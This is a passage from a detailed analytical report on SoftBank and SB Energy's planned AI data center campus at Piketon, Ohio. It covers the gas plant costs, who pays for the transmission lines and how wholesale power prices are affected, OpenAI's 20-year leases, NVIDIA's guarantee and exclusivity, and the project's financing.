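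The charge at least partly concerns Ohio. SoftBank reported that it made the arrangements to secure power for its US data center projects, including the PORTS-Pike campus, and that the projects' requirements had since changed. It did not publish a breakdown by project. The reservations exceeded the whole Ohio gas program by almost 4 gigawatts, so at least some of them were probably for other sites or spare capacity.

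SoftBank's accounts suggest that it gave up only some of its turbines. According to a Tom's Hardware headline, it gave up all 13 gigawatts, which would leave the Ohio plants without the turbines SoftBank had lined up for them. But SoftBank had paid about $9.48 billion toward the equipment by the end of September and wrote off advances of $2.85 billion, about 30 percent of that amount. It presumably still expects to get equipment, refunds or some other value for most of the remaining $6.6 billion.

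Nine days after SoftBank announced the loss, SB Energy wrote in its amended S-1 that it had "access to turbine reservations that meet our project timelines", which supports this reading. But access to a reservation is weaker than an order with a delivery date, and SB Energy does not plan to build the Ohio gas plants itself. In March its co-chief executive, Rich Hossfeld, said the first turbine would arrive within a year, so a delivery by spring 2027 would help confirm the company's claim.

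Shortly before the announcement, Elon Musk claimed that SoftBank had defaulted on turbine orders. SoftBank replied that this was "simply not correct at all". The later loss shows that SoftBank had committed to more equipment than it could use on the agreed terms, but it does not prove a default, because a buyer that pays to change or leave a contract has not defaulted on it. A SoftBank subsidiary may recover up to $2.1 billion through rebates over ten years, but only if it buys more equipment and meets other conditions, so SoftBank did not count the rebates as an asset.

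These payments are the clearest case of SoftBank using its own balance sheet to secure power for the campus, although it isn't known how much of the $9.48 billion was for Ohio. They also suggest that SoftBank is more than a hired developer. It would own no part of the gas plants, but it took on the risk of reserving scarce equipment before Japan's money was available. The joint vehicle might eventually buy the turbines from SoftBank, but SoftBank bears the cost until the vehicle has the funds to do so.

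### What $33.3 billion buys

At $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts, the cost is about $3,620 per kilowatt of capacity. Two other gas projects from 2026 show how widely this cost varies. Marcellus Drilling News' *Ohio OKs First Non-Data-Center Gas Plant Since 2019 in Carroll Co* (2026) covers Chestnut Run, a plant in eastern Ohio that the siting board approved in August. The same outlet's *NextEra Inks Final Deal, Gets $3.3B for 4.3-GW SWPA Gas Plant* (2026) covers South Mon, a project in southwestern Pennsylvania that Japan is also funding and that NextEra Energy, one of the largest American power companies, is developing.

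| Project | Cost | Capacity | Cost per kilowatt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plants for the campus, Ohio | $33.3 billion | 9.2 GW | about $3,620 | Selected in February; not financed by 19 November |
| South Mon, Pennsylvania | $17 billion | 4.3 GW | about $3,950 | Agreements signed and first money released in August |
| Chestnut Run, Ohio | $2 billion | 1.3 GW | about $1,540 | Siting certificate granted in August |

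At Chestnut Run's cost per kilowatt, 9.2 gigawatts would cost about $14 billion, or $19 billion less than the Ohio budget. Even if the $33.3 billion paid for all 10.3 gigawatts, the cost would be about $3,240 per kilowatt, more than twice Chestnut Run's.

Part of the difference may come from what the totals include. A government budget might cover interest during construction, a reserve for overruns, a share of the gas pipeline and the developer's fee, while a private company's announced figure might cover only the plant. A developer that needs many turbines quickly also pays more than one that ordered a few early. But if the first Ohio units are simple-cycle, the high price is harder to explain, because simple-cycle plants normally cost less per kilowatt than combined-cycle plants.

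The two Japan-funded projects have similar costs but different developers, which makes it less likely that SoftBank alone inflated the Ohio figure. The projects may share a generous budgeting method, or both may reflect the price of building several gigawatts very quickly, but two projects are too few to tell.

### NextEra's head start on the money

South Mon is a more useful comparison for financing than for cost. The Trump administration announced it in March, a month after announcing the Ohio plants, with no location or contracts. On 11 August, NextEra announced that it had signed definitive agreements with the Department of Commerce and the Japanese government for up to 10 gigawatts of gas plants in Pennsylvania and Texas. By then, the first $3.3 billion had been released. Marcellus Drilling News reported that the money would buy turbines.

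The US-Japan agreement can produce signed contracts and money in about five months. The Ohio project had been waiting nine months when SB Energy filed its amended S-1, and SB Energy still reported no agreement of its own with any government. Japanese funds were to pay for NextEra's turbines, while SoftBank had been paying equipment makers before any Japanese money was known to have reached Ohio.

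The comparison does not explain why Ohio is behind. NextEra has long built and run gas plants, which would make a lender's review easier, while SoftBank's affiliate has no comparable public record. The dispute over SoftBank's fee may have slowed the talks. Japan may also prefer to wait for the siting board's decision or, now that OpenAI has signed its lease, for a clearer account of who will buy the power. An agreement could be close even if SB Energy's filing doesn't mention it, because SB Energy would not be a party to it.

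### Doubts about the plants, and the backers' answers

Skepticism about the gas plants began well before the turbine loss. In May, *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) reported that analysts saw more pitfalls than promise in the partnership. In September, Latitude Media raised narrower concerns. It found SB Energy deliberately vague about the plants the whole campus depends on, and doubted that a company with so little operating history could carry out a project this large.

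Cape Fear Advisors reached a similar view from the filings, and argued that whoever controls the power has the stronger position at the site. By that reasoning, SB Energy's 20-year lease with OpenAI is less secure than it looks, because other parties must deliver the electricity the buildings need. The argument is weakened by SoftBank being both the parent of SB Energy and an affiliate of the gas developer, which gives it little reason to let either company exploit the other. This objection doesn't extend to the joint vehicle that would own the plants, because the Department of Commerce and JBIC have interests of their own.

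The climate objection applies if the plants are built and run as planned. Bloomberg expected the full project to be among the country's largest sources of carbon dioxide from electricity. Scaling Oil & Gas Watch's estimate for the first phase up to the full 9.2 gigawatts gives about 47 million tons a year. That is probably too high, because it assumes every plant runs all year at the first phase's apparent efficiency.

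The backers have responded to doubts about whether the plants will be financed and finished on time mainly by pointing to the project's benefits, which doesn't answer those doubts. Tim Walsh, the assistant energy secretary, went to Cincinnati in October to promote the investment (Steffen, 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*). Energy Secretary Chris Wright had argued in March that new generation would strengthen the grid and help hold down costs. The Department of Energy also promised that the project would cut its electricity use, or supply backup power, during emergencies and severe weather. If the operator keeps that promise, the plants could help the region when power is scarcest.

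A delay to the gas plants would not necessarily stop the first buildings, because OpenAI expects to receive its first 800 megawatts largely over AEP's existing equipment, but it would limit later ones. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Planning Giant Ohio AI Data Center Powered by Gas* (2026) gave the end of the decade as the target for installing the gas generation, while the campus is to keep growing until 2032. If the plants are late, SB Energy would have to buy more power from the PJM market, which Latitude Media thinks is already too short of capacity to supply the full campus.

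## Who pays for the power lines, and when can the site draw power?

SB Energy has promised to pay for AEP's planned $4.2 billion of power lines and substations, but the two companies have not made clear publicly whether SB Energy will pay in advance, in installments or only if something goes wrong. The first 800 megawatts, due in 2028, can mostly use AEP's existing equipment, while the rest of the campus has to wait for new lines, gas plants and a PJM study. Other customers have some protection against the cost of the lines, but less against the campus's effect on wholesale power prices.

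### The lines and substations

The new 765-kilovolt lines would meet at Baku, a substation AEP plans to build in Pike County. Each can carry six times as much energy as a 345-kilovolt line, according to AEP Ohio. The company wants several lines into the area so that the grid keeps working if one fails. The lines would hang from steel towers 155 to 200 feet tall, along a strip of land about 200 feet wide.

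| Line | Counties | Length | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baku–Gavin | Pike, Jackson, Gallia | About 51 miles | Application before the siting board |
| Hanging Rock–Baku | Pike, Scioto, Lawrence | About 33 miles new, 10 miles rebuilt | Public meetings in September; no case number by then |
| Possible third corridor | Pike, Ross, Pickaway | Not set | Feasibility study |

The Baku–Gavin project would cost about $1.1 billion, according to the Ohio Farm Bureau's landowner guide, *Jackson Pike Scioto Vinton counties, Ohio*. That is about a quarter of the $4.2 billion program. At the same cost per mile, the Hanging Rock line would add roughly $0.9 billion, leaving more than $2 billion for other substations, the possible third corridor and anything else in the total. AEP has not published a breakdown, so the total is best read as an early budget.

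AEP Ohio Transmission Company, an AEP subsidiary, has applied to build the Baku–Gavin line and would normally own it afterward, so SB Energy would be paying for a line it doesn't own. Salley (2026), in *Hearing set Oct. 27 in Jackson on 51-mile Baku-Gavin line*, reports that PJM's federal filing places some of the planned gas generation at the Gavin end. The campus therefore needs the line for more than backup, because electricity from those turbines would have to cross about 50 miles of new line to reach the computers.

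### How SB Energy might pay

A developer can cover the cost of a new line in several ways. It can pay the utility before construction starts, which leaves other customers with little risk. It can let the utility borrow the money and build the line, then repay the cost over many years through its electricity bills. Or it can guarantee the cost and pay only if its bills are lower than expected. SB Energy could describe any of these as "paying for" the lines.

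In March, AEP Ohio deferred the choice to later regulatory filings. Its project website now has the heading "Customer-Funded Project Work," but the text below still mentions only a commitment to pay. AEP's spending plans are weak evidence for repayment over time. *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026) reports that the company raised its five-year plan to $100 billion, partly to serve data centers. A utility earns a profit on its own investment in lines but generally not on money a customer gives it, so AEP has a reason to prefer financing the work itself. The article doesn't establish that the plan includes the Piketon lines.

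If AEP finances the lines and collects 12 percent of their cost each year for interest, profit, taxes, upkeep and depreciation, a plausible rate for a new line, SB Energy would owe about $500 million a year. That is more than twice its entire revenue in 2025, but it would add only about $6 per megawatt-hour if the finished campus drew 10 gigawatts around the clock. The risk for SB Energy is in the years before the campus fills up, because OpenAI will start paying rent only as completed capacity becomes available.

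### Who would pay under the ordinary rules

The owner of a new power plant in PJM's territory pays for the grid upgrades needed to connect it (PJM, 2026). But many customers usually share the cost of lines that serve growing demand, including demand from data centers, through their rates. For the largest lines, including those at 765 kilovolts, PJM normally charges half the cost across its whole territory in proportion to peak demand and the other half to the areas that use the line most. When a utility builds a line for local reasons, customers in its own area usually pay.

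Under these rules, a household in Maryland can pay for a line that serves a data center in Ohio. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's residential customers, filed a complaint about the practice in May. Its *Federal regulators side with OPC* attributes PJM's 2025 transmission plan mainly to data center growth outside Maryland. Energy Central cites a 2025 Union of Concerned Scientists report that found customers in seven PJM states were already paying for upgrades that data centers needed.

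Ohio has asked PJM to handle the Piketon lines under the state agreement approach, a rarely used alternative. PJM's *The State Agreement Approach* (2025) explains that a state can propose a line that advances its own public policy if it agrees to pay for it. New Jersey used the procedure to connect offshore wind farms. For Piketon, the approach should protect customers in the other PJM states, but it would make Ohio responsible for the cost. Ohio would then need a binding contract that passes the whole cost to SB Energy. So far, the state has signed only a study agreement, which does not necessarily commit Ohio to paying for construction.

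The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is not that contract. Amazon, Google and other technology companies signed this White House pledge, agreeing to negotiate special power rates and pay for the electricity and infrastructure their data centers need, according to MeriTalk. The Department of Energy cited the pledge in March when it promised that the $4.2 billion would come "at no cost to the public." But the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and state regulators set electricity rates, and they would need a tariff or contract to enforce.

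Ohio does have an enforceable rule for data centers. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) approved special terms for AEP Ohio's large new data center customers. They must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. They must also show that they can afford it, and they must pay an exit fee if they cancel. AEP and SB Energy planned to agree on a separate rate for the campus, with terms that could be stricter or looser. If the standard terms applied, the minimum payments would end well before the lines wore out, since transmission lines commonly last 40 years or more.

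### What AEP and the consumer advocates want

AEP presents the arrangement as a gain for existing customers. Its chief executive, Bill Fehrman, said in March that the partnership would bring billions of dollars of transmission "all without increasing customer rates." The argument for this is sound, because customers share the cost of the existing network, and a very large new customer that pays its full share leaves less for everyone else to pay. AEP Ohio was more careful than Fehrman, writing that SB Energy's payments would "help avoid increases to transmission rates for Ohio residents," which is weaker than a promise that rates will not rise.

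The Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which represents the state's residential customers, told FERC that AEP, FirstEnergy and other Ohio utilities had planned more than $4.3 billion of local lines without adequate oversight since it filed a complaint three years earlier, according to Howland (2026), in *Ohio ratepayer advocate urges FERC to resolve 3-year-old local transmission complaint*. That total is not an estimate for Piketon. In July the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel (2026) asked AEP whether a customer requesting 1,000 megawatts in Kentucky had signed a binding service agreement. The same question matters more for the 10,000-megawatt Piketon campus.

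The office also joined a filing to FERC about "cost-recovery agreements," contracts under which data centers repay costs they have caused. In *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order*, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel calls for utilities to credit the money promptly to the customers who had covered those costs. The same concern applies to Piketon. If other customers pay first and receive credits later, they are lending money to the project, even if they are eventually repaid in full.

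### The effect on wholesale prices

SB Energy's promise covers power lines, but customers also pay for enough power plants to meet peak demand. PJM buys most of this capacity through auctions, paying plant owners to be available. The auction price affects bills across the region. It rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329 for 2026–27, when it reached a cap, and the auction for 2027–28 reached the cap too.

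A small change in this price matters as much as the whole line program. PJM buys roughly 135 gigawatts of capacity, so an increase of $10 per megawatt-day costs its customers about $490 million a year. When the price is at the cap, extra demand deepens the shortage instead of raising the price. *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (Patel, 2026) describes PJM's attempts to end the shortage, including a special purchase of new capacity and rules for cutting data centers' power.

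The campus would do little harm here if each group of buildings opened with enough new generation to supply it. The first 800 megawatts may open without that generation, because they do not depend on new plants and would probably take their power from the existing market. They would add about 0.6 percent to the capacity PJM has to buy. The effect would be much larger if several more gigawatts of computers were ready before the gas plants.

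PJM has proposed that large new customers bring their own power supply or risk being cut off first when the grid is under stress. In September, the PUCO (2026) urged FERC to apply this only to data centers and cryptocurrency miners, not to traditional manufacturers. The proposal would shift much of the risk that gas plants will be late from households to OpenAI. It may be hard to carry out because, according to a source quoted by Canary Media, PJM cannot tell a utility which customers to disconnect. States have that authority, so Ohio would have to be willing to disconnect data centers before homes.

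The cost of PJM's special capacity purchase could also reach Ohio households. The White House and the region's governors want utilities to pay this cost if they serve data centers that have neither obtained new capacity nor agreed to have their power cut off, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Each state decides how its utilities divide the charge among customers. In a May letter, PJM (2026) reminded Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, and others that they had agreed to use their authority to protect residential customers. Ohio's regulator would have to turn that political commitment into rates.

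### If the campus is late or never finished

In October, AEP counted a 10.4-gigawatt SB Energy data center in Ohio among its contracted loads. Howland reports that this was the main reason AEP's contracted total rose 22 percent, to 84 gigawatts. A contracted load is a firmer basis for the lines than the "framework" of March. But AEP has used "contracted" for customers with either letters of agreement or full service agreements, so the term alone doesn't establish how much SB Energy would owe if it withdrew.

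If SB Energy withdrew now, AEP would have spent money mainly on planning, land and early equipment orders. A withdrawal would hurt other customers most around 2029 or 2030, when the lines would be built but few buildings would be open. AEP would still have to recover its investment, and the customer meant to cover it would have little rental income. Federal rules also allow a utility to seek to recover its costs from customers when it cancels a line for reasons beyond its control.

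AEP could limit these risks by requiring a deposit or a bank's letter of credit that grows with construction spending. A guarantee from SoftBank would also help, because SB Energy is small compared with the bill. No one has announced any such security for the lines. Without it, the claim that others will pay nothing depends heavily on SB Energy staying solvent. Other customers might still find the lines useful if the campus failed, but that would not make the lines worth $4.2 billion to them.

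### The first 800 megawatts

The site can take its first power before the 765-kilovolt lines are ready because the network has spare capacity. SB Energy's S-1, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, attributes that capacity partly to the retirement of the old enrichment plant. This also helps reconcile OpenAI's date of 2028 with AEP Ohio's date of 2029. AEP Ohio gave its date in an announcement about the 765-kilovolt lines, so it may have meant power over those lines.

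Some smaller lines may still be necessary. In February, before the partnership was public, AEP was seeking an easement for five new 138-kilovolt lines on federal land near Piketon, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CX-270900* (2026). They would start at an existing station and need 3.5 miles of new corridor. Five lines of that voltage could plausibly carry 800 megawatts, but the department did not link the proposed lines to the campus.

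After the first 800 megawatts, more than nine-tenths of the campus would still need to be connected. PJM's filing puts data center demand at about 9,570 megawatts, while AEP puts it at 10,400. The difference is roughly the size of the 800-megawatt first phase, so PJM may be counting only the later phases. AEP would have to add an average of about 2,400 megawatts a year, three times the first phase, from 2029 to connect those later phases by 2032.

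### The siting case and PJM's study

The siting board, which must approve the Baku–Gavin line before construction, scheduled a public hearing in Jackson for 27 October. The Ohio Environmental Council, the Buckeye Environmental Network and Save Ohio Parks, which oppose the project, planned an information session nearby that would end shortly before the hearing.

On 3 November, parties to the case filed a settlement whose conditions include PJM's study, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In Ohio, such a settlement is a recommendation to the board, which can approve, change or reject it. If the condition requires PJM to finish the study before construction starts, AEP could win the state permit and still have to wait to build. If it only requires AEP to follow the study's results, it would cause less delay. The Hanging Rock line needs its own approval.

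PJM's work began with a letter dated 15 June, in which PUCO's federal energy advocate, Sarah Parrot, requested the state agreement approach. The letter attracted little notice for almost three months, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Ohio Uses NJ Wind Tool to Fast-Track Piketon Gas/AI Power Lines* (2026), until PJM's *Transmission Expansion Advisory Committee Agenda* (2026) listed the request for discussion on 8 September. PJM filed the signed study agreement with FERC on 13 October.

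*PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach* (Howland, 2026) reports that the study will cover the 765-kilovolt lines, roughly 10 gigawatts of demand and about 10.2 gigawatts of gas generation. Studying them together makes sense because a plant's output can partly offset a data center's demand on the same network. The study could still show that upgrades are needed far from Piketon, and it isn't clear that SB Energy's promise covers those.

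The agreement partly addresses an early criticism of the project. In April, an Energy Central contributor with nine years' experience working with PJM called it "frankly, unrealistic," partly because its backers had announced it without completing any connection studies. The study now has to show that the grid can handle the campus.

### What "excess" capacity could mean

SB Energy's promise to share excess capacity with the grid covers both transmission and generation. The transmission part adds little, because AEP would own the lines and federal rules already require transmission owners to offer spare capacity to others. Some of the apparent surplus would also be backup for the campus, so AEP could not safely promise it to another customer.

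The 10.2 gigawatts of planned gas generation would also leave little power to share. Marcellus Drilling News reports that the plans include 77 GE Vernova turbines. With that many, some will usually be out of service. If 5 percent of the capacity were down for repairs, about 9.7 gigawatts would remain, slightly less than the campus needs at full load.

The gap is wider under PJM's rules, which credit gas plants with only part of their nominal capacity, recently about 60 to 80 percent, because many can fail at once in extreme cold. The planned turbines would count as 6.1 to 8.2 gigawatts. A 10-gigawatt customer has recently needed around 9 gigawatts of credited capacity, so by this measure the finished campus would rely on other plants for roughly 1 to 3 gigawatts.

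Once the campus is full, it would have a real surplus of power mainly when the computers are less busy or when cooling takes less power in winter. OpenAI could also create a surplus by slowing its computers during a heat wave or cold snap. That would help other customers most, because the region is short of power then, but it would require a contract stating how quickly and how often the campus must cut back.

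## Which AI companies will use the campus?

When officials announced the campus in March 2026, no company had publicly agreed to use it. In August, OpenAI leased all of the planned capacity for 20 years, with NVIDIA supplying the computers. The leases leave no planned space for another tenant, SoftBank's own cloud business or the public research that the Department of Energy mentioned in March. OpenAI will pay rent only for capacity that SB Energy has completed, and it can end the leases if SB Energy misses certain milestones.

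### Before OpenAI signed

In March, SB Energy spoke only of future customers. OpenAI was the most likely candidate because it was already the anchor tenant at SB Energy's data center in Milam County, Texas, and had received warrants to buy SB Energy shares in return, according to w.media's *SoftBank's AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. Masayoshi Son had also compared the Ohio campus with Stargate, his earlier venture with OpenAI.

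The Department of Energy wrote in its March release that the site "could" also support fusion, quantum and national security research. As one of the landlords, the department was in a good position to ask for some of the capacity.

Neither the department nor the companies appear to have set aside any capacity for research since then. Government scientists could still buy computing time from OpenAI, but only as ordinary customers. National security work would be harder to accommodate because it often has to run on computers isolated from everyone else's. Isolating them would require a separate agreement with OpenAI and probably a separate part of a building.

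### The 17 leases

OpenAI signed 17 leases in August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*. Cape Fear Advisors, citing the amended S-1, puts their total at 8,024 megawatts of IT capacity, in phases from 2028 through 2032.

Each building probably has its own lease, since Pike County's proposed terms also allow for up to 17 buildings. Pike County would receive some of its payments when SB Energy closes the construction financing for particular buildings, which suggests the company intends to borrow for them one at a time.

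OpenAI and NVIDIA both give the lease term as 20 years, as does *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI*, a notice from SB Energy's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reported a 10-year lease, which is almost certainly a mistake.

The 20-year term probably runs separately for each lease. Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal* quotes an NVIDIA securities filing under which the company's guarantee of a lease can last until 20 years after that lease begins. If so, OpenAI's lease on a building that opens in 2028 would run until 2048, and its lease on one that opens in 2032 would run until 2052. Separate leases could also let OpenAI give up one building and keep the rest, unless a default on one lease counts as a default on all.

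OpenAI will begin paying "only as completed capacity becomes available for lease." SB Energy therefore has to pay for each building, or borrow for it, before the building earns any rent. If SB Energy completes only ten buildings, OpenAI will presumably pay rent on ten. Under Pike County's terms, SB Energy would likewise owe the annual payments only for buildings it builds.

The companies' August announcements do not give the rent, but SB Energy's backlog allows a rough estimate. Data centers account for $430 billion of the backlog, according to Latitude Media (2026), and that amount covers about 8.8 GW-IT in Ohio and Texas. If every lease lasted 20 years at the same rate, the rent would be about $2.4 billion a year for each gigawatt, or nearly $20 billion a year for the full Ohio campus. The first 800 megawatts would bring in less than $2 billion a year. Actual rents may differ between sites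 and rise over time.

### What the landlord and the tenant each supply

Some data center landlords provide a "powered shell", a building with an electricity supply in which the tenant installs the cooling and most of the electrical equipment. Others provide a turnkey building, which is ready for the tenant's computers.

NVIDIA (2026) describes the Ohio arrangement as "land, power and shell," which sounds like the more basic kind, but SB Energy usually provides turnkey data centers. According to Quartr, the company delivers everything up to and including the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, while its customers provide the servers and chips. If Ohio follows that model, SB Energy will be responsible for the cooling and the equipment that carries power to each rack, and the tenant will be responsible for the servers and chips.

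The tenant's side will probably cost more. NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, a set of answers about the deal, values OpenAI's existing and planned use of NVIDIA equipment at roughly $600 billion through 2030. That covers 12 to 16 gigawatts, so the computers cost between $37.5 billion and $50 billion per gigawatt. Filling the Ohio campus with equipment once would cost $300 billion to $400 billion, about as much as OpenAI would pay in rent over 20 years.

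At the same prices, an 800-megawatt first phase would cost $30 billion to $40 billion. In March, SB Energy gave the same range for that phase, which supports the idea that its estimate was mostly for computers.

OpenAI would also have to replace the equipment several times during the leases, because AI chips usually become outdated within several years. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presents this as an advantage of the site, since OpenAI can install each new generation of chips in the same building and use the same power supply.

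Neither company said in its August announcement who will own the computers. OpenAI could buy them or rent them from a company that finances them. According to Futurum's *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center*, NVIDIA had introduced $500 billion of financing platforms for computing equipment a week earlier. It may therefore help arrange financing for the chips in addition to guaranteeing part of the rent.

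### How either side can get out

According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI can claim remedies, and in some cases terminate the leases, if SB Energy misses milestones. Some of these milestones concern water connections. Leases of this kind typically also set milestones for permits, power and the handover of finished space. A slightly late landlord might owe the tenant a rent reduction, while a long delay would allow the tenant to leave.

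SB Energy could finish a building on time and still be unable to hand it over if the gas plants or AEP's lines were late. The leases may give SB Energy extra time for delays that are not its fault, as many commercial contracts do. But OpenAI would have good reason to resist a broad exception, because power is the main thing it is renting.

NVIDIA's guarantee doesn't protect SB Energy against this kind of delay. NVIDIA owes nothing on a building until SB Energy has met the lease's conditions for putting it into service. If OpenAI ends a lease as its terms allow, NVIDIA's guarantee of that lease ends too. SB Energy and its lenders would then have a partly built data center and no tenant.

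SB Energy, the landlord, can also terminate a lease if the required credit support does not arrive by its deadline. It needs this right because a 20-year promise from OpenAI may not be enough for a bank without a guarantee from someone else. NVIDIA has already signed a guarantee for the first 4.25 GW-IT. It included the guarantee in its quarterly report, with the tenant's name redacted, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center Project*.

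NVIDIA can also influence who uses the campus if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults, or stops paying. According to the filing quoted by Constellation Research, NVIDIA can take over the lease, require SB Energy to look for another tenant, start a sale, or let the lease end. It can also delay the choice for up to a year while paying certain costs. If NVIDIA took over the lease, it would have a data center full of its own equipment and would presumably rent the computers out. If it required SB Energy to look for another tenant, it would have an obvious reason to favor a company that uses NVIDIA chips.

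### How much of the campus is reserved for NVIDIA equipment

NVIDIA and SB Energy (2026) jointly announced that NVIDIA would be the exclusive provider of computing infrastructure at the campus, without limiting this to part of it. OpenAI described the site the same way. A wire report carried by Euronext applies the exclusivity to a facility of up to 8 gigawatts. Futurum concludes that the guarantee closes OpenAI's largest planned campus to AMD, which sells competing AI chips, and Broadcom, which helps companies design their own.

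NVIDIA's own answers about the deal suggest a narrower commitment. NVIDIA links the exclusive site to its support for about 4 gigawatts. It also counts about 12 gigawatts of total OpenAI commitments, rising to 16 only if it extends the Ohio arrangement beyond the first 4.25 gigawatts. If NVIDIA were certain to supply the whole campus, it would probably have included the second half in the 12 gigawatts.

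Both accounts could be right. OpenAI may have agreed to use only NVIDIA equipment across the campus, while NVIDIA counts as firm business only the capacity it has guaranteed. Or the exclusivity may extend beyond the first 4.25 GW-IT only if NVIDIA exercises its option. Either way, NVIDIA is the exclusive supplier for the first 4.25 GW-IT and the likely, but not certain, supplier for the remaining 3.75 GW-IT.

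OpenAI has already leased the remaining capacity that NVIDIA and SB Energy say NVIDIA has an option "to take." By exercising the option, NVIDIA would most likely extend its guarantee to the remaining leases and secure a place for its equipment in those buildings. If the buildings are equal in size, the first 4.25 GW-IT would fill nine of them almost exactly, and the option would cover the other eight.

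Those eight leases look less secure than the first nine because OpenAI has signed for the whole campus but currently has a known guarantor for only about half of it. If the eight leases also require credit support and NVIDIA declines its option, OpenAI would have to find another guarantor or become creditworthy enough not to need one. Otherwise, SB Energy could terminate those leases.

Exclusivity weakens OpenAI's bargaining position. If NVIDIA raised its prices, OpenAI could not threaten to fill these buildings with AMD chips, although it could still use other suppliers elsewhere. Switching later would also be awkward because NVIDIA's DSX platform, the design chosen for the campus, covers the facilities as well as the hardware and software. A building designed for one company's racks and cooling needs may require expensive changes to suit another's.

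### What OpenAI plans to run there

OpenAI says it needs the capacity for "frontier training and growing demand for our products." Training a new model usually requires a very large number of chips to exchange data constantly. Answering users' requests takes less coordination, so a company can spread that work over many smaller sites. A single campus of this size is therefore most valuable for training. OpenAI has not announced how it will divide the capacity between the two uses, and it could move computers from one to the other as its needs change.

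Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 4,096 AMD chips ordered for another Ohio data center will draw about 10 megawatts, including cooling. At that rate, a 10-gigawatt campus would run about 4 million chips. The actual number could be much lower, since newer chips tend to use more power each.

With so many chips, some will always be failing, and one failure can interrupt a training job running on thousands of others. OpenAI and NVIDIA plan to design, test and commission the data center together. They have also promised a technical paper on how to keep large clusters running longer between interruptions by screening components better and using software to manage work around faults. This emphasis on cluster-wide reliability is another sign that OpenAI expects to do a lot of training in Ohio.

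OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave broader examples in the joint release, such as finding new medicines and starting businesses. OpenAI's customers might use its models for these purposes, but his examples are not a commitment to reserve any of the campus for medical research or Ohio companies.

### Is there room for anyone else?

The leases cover 8,024 megawatts of a campus planned for 8 gigawatts of IT capacity, and there are as many leases as planned buildings. The power supply also suggests little room for more computers. AEP counts 10.4 gigawatts of contracted load for the campus, and OpenAI's computers would need about 10 gigawatts at the planned ratio of total power to IT capacity. The difference could run about 300 megawatts of extra computers, but it is more likely a margin for hot days, when cooling takes more power.

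This also leaves no space for SB Neo, SoftBank's own cloud business. A SoftBank affiliate is renting Cosmos, in Austin, but Renaissance Capital lists only OpenAI as the customer in Ohio.

Another company could still use the campus by renting space or computers from OpenAI, if the leases allow that. Buildings could also become available if OpenAI ended some of the leases or defaulted. Expanding the campus would take the longest, because SB Energy would need more power at a site where most of the planned supply does not yet exist.

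### Relying on one tenant

SB Energy warned investors in its S-1 that it is "substantially dependent" on OpenAI. OpenAI has leased more than 99 percent of SB Energy's contracted data center capacity, including Milam County. The SoftBank affiliate at Cosmos accounts for the rest, so none of SB Energy's data center customers is independent of its investors.

The dependence is very one-sided. SB Energy has agreed to buy at least $50 million of software and services from OpenAI through 2028, according to TechRepublic. That minimum is less than one day's estimated rent on the full campus.

 

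OpenAI plans to pay from its revenue and cash flow as the business grows, and from money it raises from investors. Both depend on continued confidence in AI. A profitable company could pay rent from its existing income through a few bad years, but OpenAI is counting partly on growth that has not happened yet. The phased start helps because the rent would begin at less than a tenth of its eventual level and would not reach the full amount until 2032. OpenAI would need money for the computers much sooner, because it can't use a building until they are installed.

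There is still a good case for a long contract. SB Energy could hardly borrow enough to build the campus without a tenant committed to paying rent for long enough to cover the loans. OpenAI gets a very large site with its own planned power supply, and pays no rent while it waits. Land, buildings and power lines also last for decades, so a 20-year lease can be reasonable even though the chips will be obsolete much sooner.

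The Next Web's *SB Energy gave OpenAI $5.5bn in warrants to sign a 20-year lease* discusses who bears the risk if demand disappoints. OpenAI would bear it at first, because it would owe rent on finished buildings whether or not it needed them. For unfinished buildings, much of the risk could return to SB Energy. If OpenAI wanted less space, it would have a strong incentive to hold SB Energy strictly to its milestones, and a late power plant might let it out of the lease.

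SB Energy's prospects would then depend on finding a replacement. Elon Musk wrote in late November that rental prices were rising for large, connected blocks of computing and falling for small ones, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Musk has an interest in that market. Constellation Research reported that his company SpaceX has sold all the capacity of its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Still, the sale shows that a leading AI developer will take over an entire data center built for someone else. But few companies could use several gigawatts in southern Ohio, and if OpenAI had failed because demand for AI was weak, those companies would probably be cutting back too.

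## How is the data center to be paid for?

SB Energy expects to spend about $173 billion on data centers over roughly six years, mostly in Ohio, and will have to borrow most of it. OpenAI's rent is supposed to repay the loans. NVIDIA has agreed to cover part of the loss if OpenAI stops paying, but its guarantee applies only to the first half of the campus and generally starts when a building is ready for use. SB Energy does not appear to have announced a construction loan for Ohio. Its planned share sale, once expected in September, would raise only 3 or 4 percent of the $173 billion.

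### SB Energy's accounts

At the end of September 2026, SB Energy had $997 million in unrestricted cash and another $1.16 billion reserved for particular purposes, according to Quartr's summary of the amended S-1. It owed $4.6 billion, including $1.2 billion due within a year. Spending $173 billion evenly over six years would take about $79 million a day, so the unrestricted cash would pay for less than two weeks of construction.

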